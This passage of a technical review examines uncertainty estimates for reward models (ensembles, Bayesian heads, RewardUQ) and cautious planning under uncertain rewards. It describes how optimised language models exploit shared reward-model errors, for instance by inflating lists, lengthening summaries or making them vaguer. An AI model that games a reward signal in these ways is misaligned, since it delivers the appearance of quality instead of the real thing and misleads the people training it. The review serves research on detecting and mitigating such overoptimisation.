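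The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on the assistant data, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The models diverged after optimisation. When one reward model picked the best of $n$ responses, models from other pretraining runs scored that response much lower than the first model did. Models from the same pretraining run gave it higher scores than those from other runs. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Researchers call a training process *underspecified* when it produces models that perform equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere.

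A simple decomposition explains why the pretraining seed matters for uncertainty. For a given response, write the error of the model with pretraining seed $i$ and fine-tuning seed $j$ as

$$e_{ij} = c + p_i + f_{ij}$$

Here $c$ is the part that all the models share, $p_i$ comes from the pretraining run, and $f_{ij}$ comes from fine-tuning. Ensemble members that share a pretraining run differ only in $f_{ij}$, so their spread omits $c$ and $p_i$. The spread also reflects $p_i$ when the members come from different runs. It never reflects $c$, however many members the ensemble has, and averaging the members doesn't reduce $c$.

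The results for ensembles are consistent with this. Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models and compared the Reddit summaries they chose with ordinary outputs of the language model. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged the comparisons. With the largest reward models, it preferred the summaries chosen by a single model 85.3% of the time on average, those chosen by an ensemble from one pretraining run 87.3%, and those chosen by an ensemble from five runs 90%. The ensembles also did better when the judge was a separate language model that had not been trained on those data, but with this judge there were more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse.

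These gains don't show that the disagreement itself was informative, because averaging five models also cancels some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tried lowering scores when the models disagreed, and found little difference from the plain average, which was usually the best method or close to it. If disagreement had been a good guide to error, the more cautious scores should have had a clearer advantage.

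Differences between ensemble members' rewards can also be meaningless, because comparisons don't determine the constant that each member adds to its rewards for a prompt. If one member gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1 and another gives them 7 and 6, both make the same prediction about which response people will choose, but their rewards for each response differ by 5. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

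The shared error $c$ was large in some cases. In the assistant data, about 8% of responses contained a list in a certain format, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning, this share rose to roughly 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble as a whole. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Summaries from models trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped their numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The members rewarded the same habits even though they came from different pretraining runs.

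Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation pushes responses into regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same way. The list example shows that this can happen even when the data provide little evidence for the shared prediction, since lists were equally common among good and bad responses.

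### More favourable results with a synthetic true reward

Coste, Anwar and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Instead of human raters, they used a large "gold" reward model to label the training comparisons for smaller proxy models and to judge the final responses. Ensembles of the proxies reduced the harm from optimisation, whether the program used their average score, their lowest score or a score adjusted for disagreement among them.

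This design makes the true reward available for every response, including strange ones. But the gold model is also a neural network, and if it overrates lists, a response full of lists counts as a real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained on human preferences and looked by hand for habits such as filling responses with lists, which probably explains part of the difference. They also trained to convergence at each strength of the distance penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the scores during a training run.

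Yang and colleagues used the same kind of synthetic test for a Bayesian method. They fine-tuned a proxy with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. A Laplace approximation then gave a normal distribution over the correction's weights, with covariance $\Sigma$. If $g(x,y)$ lists how much the reward changes when each of those weights changes slightly, the variance of the reward is

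$$\Lambda(x,y) = g(x,y)^{\top}\,\Sigma\; g(x,y)$$

This is the linear formula with $g$ in place of the features. It covers weights inside the network as well as in the last layer.

The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the proxy 70 million and the language model 1.4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 12,500 responses to study best-of-$n$ selection. As $n$ grew, the gold score of the proxy's choice eventually fell. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the proxy's score gave considerably better gold scores, and combining the method with an ensemble improved on the ensemble alone. The average penalty on the proxy's chosen responses also grew with $n$, which is the most encouraging evidence here that estimated uncertainty rises under optimisation, as it should.

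This evidence is still indirect, because average uncertainty and average error can both increase with $n$ even if uncertainty is a poor predictor of which of two responses the proxy overrates more. The experiment produced a proxy score, a gold score and an uncertainty for each of about 12.5 million responses, enough to compute the correlation between uncertainty and error directly, but Yang and colleagues report only the effect on average scores.

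The test was also milder than it looks, because the proxy had learned from pairs of responses written by the same language model that wrote the 12,500 candidates. Best-of-n selection only picks from responses this model would write, including rare ones, while reinforcement learning can produce responses it would never write.

### RewardUQ: four methods under the same conditions

These experiments used different data, models and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, tested four common methods under the same conditions. For every response, each method outputs a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which give an interval from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$, where $\beta$ is a scaling factor.

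| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small heads | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of LoRA adapters | 8 separately trained corrections to all layers of the language model | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random masks applied before the last layer of one fine-tuned model | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | A normal distribution over the weights of a linear last layer, on a frozen language model | 32 billion |

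The dropout method trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward output. It computes a response's reward from how much training raised the response's probability.

RewardUQ trained each method on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback with about 62,000 comparisons, Skywork with 77,000 and Tulu 3 with 273,000. It tested every method on a fourth dataset, RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Training started from either a general Qwen 3 language model with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or a Skywork model with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are versions of Qwen 3 that their developers had already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons.

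The main measure counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let $a$ be the share of all comparisons that the model gets right, $c_T$ the share on which it is confident and right, and $c_F$ the share on which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score is

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{c_T}{a + \alpha(1-a)} - \frac{c_F}{(1-a) + \alpha a}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, so it measures whether uncertainty is higher where the model is wrong. With $\alpha = 1$, it is the share of all predictions that are confident and right minus the share that are confident and wrong. RewardUQ used $\alpha = 0.2$ as a compromise, so accuracy also affects the result. The two models in this example are hypothetical.

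| Model | Right | Confident when right | Confident when wrong | $RS_0$ | $RS_{0.2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, always confident | 90% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.62 |
| Less accurate, more often unsure when wrong | 70% | 60% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The first model has no usable uncertainty but gets the higher score at $\alpha = 0.2$. A model can therefore get a high ranking score with poor uncertainty estimates, so readers have to consider the score together with the rates of confident errors, which RewardUQ also reports.

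No method was consistently best. The Bayesian linear head led in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small heads when trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that freeze the language model improved greatly when they started from a Skywork model. When they started from a general Qwen 3 model, they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout, which can adjust the network's internal features to the task. RewardUQ concludes that most earlier studies, which typically started from general models, could have done better with a different starting model.

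The ranking score improved with model size, but by less and less, which RewardUQ attributes to greater overconfidence. As models grew, the share of confident errors fell more slowly than the share of confident correct predictions rose.

The predicted probabilities were reasonable on average. Within groups of comparisons with similar predictions, the average gap between predicted and observed preference rates was typically below 0.10. The amount by which observed rates fell outside the predicted bounds was typically below 0.04, but this second error rose sharply at 32 billion parameters for the ensemble of small heads when it started from a general model. The second error penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so a model that gave every comparison a range from 0% to 100% would have an error of zero.

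### A Bayesian head that ignores people's answers

The Bayesian linear head shows most clearly what such an uncertainty estimate responds to. Its features are the frozen language model's *embedding* $z$ of a prompt and response, and the reward is $\theta \cdot z$. With $d_k$ as the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in comparison $k$, the Laplace approximation has the same form as for the linear model trained on comparisons:

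$$H = \sum_k w_k\, d_k d_k^{\top} + \lambda I, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}$$

The weight $w_k$ is $p_k(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the preference. The term $\lambda$ comes from the prior. The weights change whenever the estimate of $\theta$ changes, so updating $H$ as new comparisons arrive takes a lot of computation. RewardUQ therefore follows earlier work and sets every $w_k$ to 1.

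With this change, $u$ no longer depends on people's answers. If someone had preferred the other response in a pair, $d_k$ would change sign, but $d_k d_k^{\top}$ would stay the same. The uncertainty of every response would therefore not change even if people had reversed all their answers or chosen at random. It depends only on the embeddings of the new response and the compared responses. The linear model with known noise had the same property.

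The unweighted version also overstates the information in each comparison. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most one quarter, a comparison contributes at least four times as much to $H$ as it would with its proper weight. Where the data outweigh the prior, $u$ is at most half its value under the Laplace approximation. The scaling factor $\beta$ can correct the overall level of $u$, but comparisons with a clear winner, whose proper weight is close to zero, still count as much as those that split people evenly.

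Another problem is that the formula treats each response separately. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates. The first depends only on the prompt and is 1 for both responses, while the second is 1 for one response and 0 for the other. After 100 such comparisons with $\lambda = 0.01$, the weight on the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.10. But the first coordinate cancels in every comparison, so its weight keeps the prior standard deviation of 10, and $u$ is about 10 for both responses. With the $\beta$ of 0.5 that RewardUQ used for this method, the model would count as confident only if the two rewards differed by more than 10. The uncertainty of their difference, $\sqrt{d^{\top}H^{-1}d}$ with $d$ the difference between the two embeddings, is only 0.10. Real embeddings don't separate this cleanly into shared and differing coordinates, but any component that the two responses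 share has this effect.

This dependence on geometry probably explains why the starting model matters so much. A general language model arranges responses in whatever way helps it predict text, so the directions that matter to people may be weak in its embeddings. Training on 26 million comparisons strengthens those directions, but it may also cause feature collapse, in which a new exploit gets the same embedding, and therefore the same $u$, as a familiar response.

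### What a change of dataset tests

For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, RewardBench is a harder test than held-out training data because its prompts, response writers and raters are different. If the model's uncertainty is still higher on the comparisons it gets wrong, that is evidence that its uncertainty estimates are informative beyond the training dataset.

Nobody selected the RewardBench responses for their high scores from the reward model under test. Suppose a reward model vastly overrates one response in a thousand, with high confidence each time. RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs of responses, so a test of that size would contain about six overrated responses, too few to noticeably affect an average. A program that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses would have at least one overrated response among them 63% of the time, and would then probably pick one.

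A new dataset may also contain only familiar kinds of responses, because many preference datasets collect the answers of similar chatbots to similar requests. The new maps in the tests of Gaussian-process rewards had the same limitation. RewardUQ left out reinforcement learning to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the many other choices that affect training.

### Error and uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

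In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained three reward models, each of which outputs a mean and a spread for several qualities of a response, such as helpfulness and coherence. The spread within one model is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between models is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. They used numerical calculations as unfamiliar inputs because language models tend to be bad at them, and both measures were much larger on these inputs. On 2,000 held-out prompts, the models were also more accurate where their uncertainty was low.

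Neither of these results shows whether uncertainty tracks error on unfamiliar inputs. The arithmetic results show that uncertainty can rise on a different kind of input, but the experiment doesn't compare that uncertainty with the size of the error. The results on held-out prompts link uncertainty to error, but those prompts are familiar. Arithmetic is also easy to distinguish from ordinary conversation, whereas a response that exploits a reward model may look like a good answer with one odd feature.

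In other experiments, Lou and colleagues found that penalising or discarding uncertain responses made training more successful. This is some evidence that the uncertainty estimates were useful under optimisation, but it doesn't show which errors the estimates missed.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models' scores varied widely even for a correct answer to the easy question of who created Superman. Some of this variation may come from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores for a prompt, so it doesn't prove that the models would disagree about which of two answers is better.

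Their mathematical analysis assumes that each score is the true reward plus noise that has mean zero and is independent across responses. The errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found violate both assumptions, because the ensemble members shared a general tendency to overrate lists. Guarantees derived from these assumptions therefore don't cover shared errors.

Work on mathematical reasoning offers a better way to measure the true reward. A *process reward model* scores a partial solution by the probability that it will end in the correct answer. Researchers can estimate that probability without human raters or a gold model by having a language model finish the solution many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on problems that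 combine images and text, leaving out one collection of geometry problems. The model's errors centred on zero for familiar problems but were substantially larger for the geometry problems.

Qiao and colleagues also separate two causes of error. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the language model used to make the training data completes a solution correctly, and $q_2$ the chance for the language model that later uses the scores. The error of a prediction $r$ is then

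$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2)$$

The first part reflects how well the reward model learned, and the second reflects the change of language model. If a strong model completes a partial solution 80% of the time and a weak one 40%, a perfectly trained reward model will predict 0.8 and be wrong by 0.4 for the weak one. More training data from the strong model would only increase its confidence in the 0.8. In their experiments with a weaker language model, the scores were too high on average, and the bias was greater on unfamiliar problems. They estimated each true success rate from 16 attempts, so chance alone gives each estimate a standard deviation of up to 0.125, but this noise can't explain a consistent bias.

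These measurements show that errors grow on unfamiliar problems, but they do not show that uncertainty estimates grow with them. As a remedy, Qiao and colleagues propose an ensemble in which a second network sets the weight of each member's prediction for each problem. They then shift weight towards the lower predictions. They report more accurate scores on several benchmarks. However, the second network also learns from a limited set of problems, so the weights it assigns may be unreliable on unfamiliar ones too. The final score is also a weighted average, so it cannot be lower than the lowest prediction. If every member predicts 0.8 when the correct score is 0.4, the ensemble still predicts 0.8.

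### An experiment that would settle the point

Researchers have not yet measured how uncertainty relates to error on responses produced by optimisation. Existing work provides the components for such a test. Gleave and Irving compared uncertainty with a known error, Eisenstein and colleagues optimised language models against reward models with different pretraining, and RewardUQ provides four methods that researchers can run under the same conditions.

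A combined experiment would train all four methods on the same comparisons and add an ensemble with separate pretraining runs. Researchers would then optimise a language model against each reward model and save its responses at several stages. For the true reward, they could use problems with checkable answers or collect fresh human judgements of the saved responses. A gold reward model would be cheaper, but it should come from different pretraining and different data so that it is less likely to share the errors under study. At every stage, they would pair responses to the same prompt, so that the arbitrary constants in the rewards cancel, and compare the estimated uncertainty of each reward difference with its actual error.

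The researchers should report the correlation between uncertainty and error separately for each stage of training. If both increase during training, pooling the stages would produce a positive correlation even if uncertainty were useless for distinguishing between two responses from the same stage. A rise in average uncertainty could still justify an alarm that stops training, but choosing between responses requires a correlation within a stage.

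If that correlation held up as optimisation became stronger, and the intervals still contained the true differences about as often as they should, the results would support the view that neural networks can indicate when their own predictions are unreliable. If errors grew while the correlation fell towards zero, developers would need a way to detect the errors from outside the reward model. The results may well differ between kinds of error. For example, uncertainty estimates might be high for the gibberish about quality but low for the lists. Researchers should therefore also examine the most overrated responses one by one.

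A second run should optimise the language model against the reward minus a penalty for uncertainty. This optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates and that have low estimated uncertainty, so an uncertainty estimate that did well in the first run could still fail in the second.

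## What a system should do when the reward of a novel state is uncertain

An accurate uncertainty estimate doesn't change what a system does unless its decision rule uses the estimate. Maximising expected reward ignores it once the system has no more to learn, as with the robot that made paperclips and staples, and a short calculation shows why. For a policy $\pi$, let $N_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The return under a reward function $r$ is the sum of $N_\pi(s)\,r(s)$ over all states, and its average over the posterior is

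$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\sum_s N_\pi(s)\, r(s)\Big] = \sum_s N_\pi(s)\, \mathbb{E}_r[r(s)]$$

The average moves inside the sum because $N_\pi(s)$ depends on how the world works, not on which reward function is true. The right-hand side is the return under a single reward function, the posterior mean. A system that maximises it therefore chooses the same policy as a system that is certain that the posterior mean is the true reward function. This holds whether the posterior comes from a linear model, a Gaussian process or an ensemble.

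The step fails if the system can learn before it acts. A robot that asks about lava and then follows the answer visits lava under some reward functions but not others, so $N_\pi(s)$ varies with $r$. That is why uncertainty led the assistant in the folder example to wait.

### One unknown tile

Bajgar and colleagues illustrate the effect of risk aversion with a small grid world in which the learner knows the reward of every tile except one almost exactly. Its prior for that tile's reward has mean −1 and standard deviation 10, and rewards lose 20% of their value with each step. The learner sees one demonstration, which leaves it unclear whether to cross that tile. It then has to get from a corner to the goal, either through the tile or by a longer route.

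If the learner values each reward at its posterior mean, the path through the tile is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so it crosses the tile. If it instead values each reward at the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of the path through the tile falls to 2.7 and the learner takes the detour.

Each standard deviation subtracted lowers the path's value by about 2.65. Subtracting one would leave it at 5.35, still slightly ahead of the detour. The decision depends on the multiplier, which the designer has to choose because the posterior doesn't determine it.

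Caution can considerably reduce expected return when the posterior is only approximate. In the 100 random grid worlds, choosing a policy for the worst 10% of ValueWalk's sampled reward functions lowered the expected return under the posterior from 112 to 108 and raised the worst-case average by about 2. With QVIRL, the same approach lowered the expected return from 106 to 90 and raised the worst-case average by only 0.7, less than its standard error. AVRIL's cautious policy did better than its ordinary one on both measures, but the ordinary policy was worse than random under the true reward.

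### Planning for the worst case

The robots in Lavaland planned for the worst reward function in a sample $w_1, \dots, w_n$ from the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two versions. The first finds the worst reward function for a whole route $\xi$, and the second finds it separately for each state on the route:

$$\max_\xi \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(\xi) \qquad\qquad \max_\xi \sum_{s \in \xi} \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(s)$$

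Suppose a route crosses one patch of marsh and one of gravel. One sampled reward function gives marsh −5 and gravel 1, and the other gives marsh 1 and gravel −5. The whole route is worth −4 under both. The per-state rule uses the lower reward for each patch, −5, and values the route at −10, although neither reward function gives a total that low. If a detour is worth −6, an agent that evaluates whole routes crosses the two patches, while one that uses the per-state rule takes the detour.

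The per-state rule is easier to compute because it defines one new reward function that any ordinary planner can maximise. It was also substantially more robust in the preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because they sampled only a limited number of reward functions from the posterior. Suppose each of three unfamiliar terrains is bad under an independent 10% of the posterior. A sample of 100 reward functions almost certainly includes one that penalises any given terrain, but the chance that it includes one that penalises all three is only about 10%. A planner that looks for a single worst reward function will therefore usually underestimate the danger of a route that crosses all three.

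### Why worst-case planning needs a reference point

A worst-case planner's choice can depend on an arbitrary detail of how the designer encodes the features. Suppose a robot can take a new road or an old one, and its sample contains two linear reward functions. Under A, the new road is worth 5 and the old one 0. Under B, the new road is worth 1 and the old one 2. The planner picks the new road because its worst case is 1, while the old road's is 0. Subtracting the old road's feature vector from both roads keeps the difference between them the same under each reward function. But the old road is now worth 0 under both, and the new road is worth 5 under A and -1 under B, so the planner picks the old road.

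| Encoding | New road under A and B | Old road under A and B | Choice by average | Choice by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 and 1 | 0 and 2 | New | New |
| Old road's features set to 0 | 5 and −1 | 0 and 0 | New | Old |
| New road's features set to 0 | 0 and 0 | −5 and 1 | New | New |

In general, an action whose features are all zero is worth 0 under every reward function. A worst-case planner then chooses it over any alternative that even one sampled reward function rates below it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point, and they subtract a constant $c_i$ from the value of every route under $w_i$. They compare three choices:

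- **The initial state.** If its features are zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about everything else. That is harmless in a grid world but not for a car on a motorway.
- **The behaviour from training.** The robot falls back on routes whose average features match those it would have produced on the training map.
- **The other available routes.** Here $c_i = \log \int \exp(w_i \cdot \phi(\xi))\, d\xi$, which makes the adjusted value the log probability that a Boltzmann-rational person with weights $w_i$ would take the route. The robot picks a route that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every reward function. In the example, the worst case is −1.3 for the new road and −5.0 for the old one, so it takes the new road.

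The training behaviour worked best in their tests. They suggest this was because the robot could usually find a route on the test maps that resembled its training routes. They expect the best choice to vary with the situation.

When people provide demonstrations, the system can use the demonstrator as the reference point and judge a policy by how much more or less reward it earns than the demonstrator under each reward function. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that this lets a system imitate the demonstrator where the reward is uncertain and outperform the demonstrator where the posterior has little uncertainty.

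### The prior mean has the same effect

Gaussian processes have a similar problem even without risk aversion. Far from the data, the predicted reward returns to the prior mean, usually 0, and how good a reward of 0 is depends on the scale. Suppose the coffee robot's user rates cups from −2 to 2 and gives one spoon of sugar a 1. The robot predicts 0 for five spoons, so it prefers that cup to any cup with a negative rating and might try it. On a scale from 1 to 5, one spoon would get a 4, but the prediction for five spoons would still be 0. That is below the lowest possible rating, so the robot would never try five spoons unless the designer recentred the scores. In navigation, where each step on familiar ground often has a small negative reward, a prior mean of 0 makes unknown ground look better than any known path.

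A designer can use this effect deliberately. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward but whose prior allows for a very bad reward $-L$, although true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. Suppose familiar behaviour earns 0.9 and a new plan would earn 1 unless it leads to $-L$. With $L = 99$, the agent rejects the plan if it puts the chance of $-L$ above 0.1%, because it could gain only 0.1 but lose 99.9. Maximising expected reward is therefore enough to make this agent cautious. Whenever its predicted value drops to −1 or lower, a trusted mentor takes over. The mentor has to know a safe action but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

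Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that if a short computer program can recognise some kind of event, the agent's own planning won't cause such an event before a mentor has. However, the agent is an idealisation that no computer can run exactly, and it observes its rewards instead of inferring them from people. The proofs assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, as does the calibration theorem for faithful inference.

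### Avoiding good surprises as well as bad ones

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a risk-averse robot avoids "potentially good things, like a giant pot of gold" as well as lava. When the posterior over rewards is wide enough to include both good and bad outcomes, a worst-case planner accounts only for the bad ones.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A self-driving car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, but a vacuum robot has little reason to avoid an unfamiliar floor pattern. They criticise robots that never cross a patch of red flooring because it might be lava. Their method, BROIL, maximises a weighted average of the expected return and the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average return in the worst cases, such as the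 worst 5%. The designer chooses the weight and that percentage.

CVaR differs from the 5% tail that Brown and Niekum reported for Atari games. They reported the *value at risk*, which is the return at the boundary of the worst 5% of cases, so it doesn't reflect how bad those cases are. A route worth 10 with probability 97% and −100 with probability 3% has an expected value of 6.7 and a 5% value at risk of 10, but a CVaR of −56. CVaR is also easier to optimise. With a finite sample of reward functions, BROIL finds the best policy by linear programming, whereas finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard.

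A penalty on variance can also be too high. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* warns that a system may then prefer a harmful action whose reward it is sure of. If the penalty is 100 times the variance, an action with an expected reward of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 scores −4, so the system would rather take a certain reward of −3.

### Asking instead of avoiding

A system that can ask about a novel state's reward has a third option besides entering it or staying away. Suppose an unknown tile is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, staying away is worth 0, and asking reduces the total reward by 1. Entering without asking is worth 0 on average. Asking first is worth 4 on average, because the system enters only if the tile is worth 10, which gives an average of 5, minus 1 for asking.

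But a strict worst-case planner wouldn't ask. In the worst case the tile is bad, so asking lowers the return by 1 and achieves nothing, while ignoring the tile leaves the return unchanged. Worst-case planning can therefore keep a robot off unknown ground but also stop it from finding out what is there. A planner that weights the expected return and the CVaR equally would value asking at 1.5 and would ask.

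Active inverse reward design uses a separate rule for questions. Mindermann and colleagues score each possible query $q$ by how much the answer should reveal about the true reward $r$:

$$\mathcal{H}[\text{answer} \mid q] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathcal{H}[\text{answer} \mid q, r]\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain if the true reward were known. A query between two equally good options has an unpredictable answer, but the formula gives it a value of zero because both answers would be equally likely under every reward function.

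The experiments involved choosing among 100 flights and navigating a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. They measured how much reward the program lost in new environments compared with the best possible policy. Even randomly chosen small queries led to smaller losses than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five queries. The program always planned with the posterior mean, so its uncertainty affected only which queries it made.

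One of their experiments shows how misspecification can undermine this approach. When the true reward contained interactions between features but the program assumed a linear reward, its posterior became narrow while its choices in new environments remained poor. A posterior that narrow gives the program little reason to ask more questions. Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as lava.

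*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* therefore moves the questions to the environments where the system is deployed. The system collects new environments into a batch, asks the same question separately in each, and updates its posterior before the next batch. In the meantime it plans cautiously, either by assuming the worst sampled reward in each state or by penalizing variance.

In a 12×12 grid world, the original method came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never fully identified the reward. The batch version identified it exactly after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. Asking about different environments is evidently more informative than asking repeatedly about one. Of the four risk-averse planners tested, the one that subtracted the variance once from the mean did best. But all four were simple, and while the reward was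 still uncertain, even the best earned much less than a planner that used only the mean. Some robots stayed near the start instead of heading for the goal, a problem the paper calls *blindness to success*.

Another experiment introduced new features with each batch. The program needed about 40 answers, and while it was very uncertain, the variance of its cautious routes was almost half that of the routes planned with the mean. However, the model had a weight for every feature from the beginning, and the experiment only held the new features' values at zero until a later batch. This corresponds to lava with its own feature, where a linear posterior stays uncertain anyway. A program also simulated the human answers, as in the original method. Because questions come only after the robot has encountered the new environments, cautious planning is its only protection on the first encounter.

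Choosing the most informative question can also waste people's time. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that neither high variance nor novelty is enough to justify a question, because an answer is useful only if it could change the decision. In the unknown-tile example, if the detour were worth 20, the learner would take it under almost any plausible reward for the tile, so it would have no reason to ask. Under the paper's rule, a system should ask if some possible answer would improve its decision by more than the cost of the question, but act on the answer only if valid bounds show that the suggested action is close enough to the best one.

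### Penalties in language-model training

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they can build caution into the reward. As before, training maximises the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the distance from the original model $\pi_0$. The best policy gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. If developers have a distribution over $r$ instead of a single value, they have to choose which value to use in this formula. Averaging the whole objective over that distribution again amounts to using the mean.

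Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two alternatives. In the first, $e^{r/\lambda}$ is the probability that a response counts as optimal, and they average this probability over the uncertain reward. In the second, an imagined adversary replaces the reward distribution $p$ with a worse one, $Q$, but pays $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)$ for the change. The resulting effective rewards are

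$$r_{\text{opt}} = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big], \qquad r_{\text{rob}} = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big]$$

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, these equal $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\lambda)$ and $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\lambda)$. The first raises the reward of uncertain responses because the exponential gives extra weight to high values, which would encourage a language model to exploit the reward model's errors. The second lowers the reward of uncertain responses. Suppose $\lambda = 1$, and the reward has mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for an unfamiliar response, and mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5 for a familiar one. Training on the mean multiplies the odds of the unfamiliar response over the familiar one by 4.5, while training on the pessimistic reward multiplies them by 0.7.

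The pessimistic formula includes the rules that Coste and colleagues tested on ensembles. It approaches the ensemble's average as $\lambda$ grows and the lowest member's score as $\lambda$ shrinks. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean matches the formula exactly for a normal distribution but can fail badly for others. The table shows a hypothetical ensemble in which eight members score a response at 2 and two score it at −2, for a mean of 1.2.

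| $\lambda$ | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus $\sigma^2/2\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any member. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default because ensembles are usually too small to show the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71%.

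The paper presents $1/2\lambda$ as a principled size for the penalty, but this depends on using the same $\lambda$ for the distance penalty and for the adversary. It does this for simplicity and includes the caveat that the two values needn't be equal, so developers still have to decide how cautious to be. The paper is also purely theoretical and doesn't test whether the formula improves training.

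The reference-point problem also affects worst-case rules, because each ensemble member's scores for a prompt include an arbitrary constant. If one member scores two responses 2 and 1 and another scores them 6 and 7, the members disagree about which response is better, but the first member gives both responses the lower score, so a worst-case rule would follow that member alone. Developers can avoid this by measuring each member's scores relative to a reference response to the same prompt.

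None of these formulas corrects an error that all the ensemble members share. Developers could refer uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model, but they would not refer a response that every member overrates by the same amount, because the members would agree on its reward.
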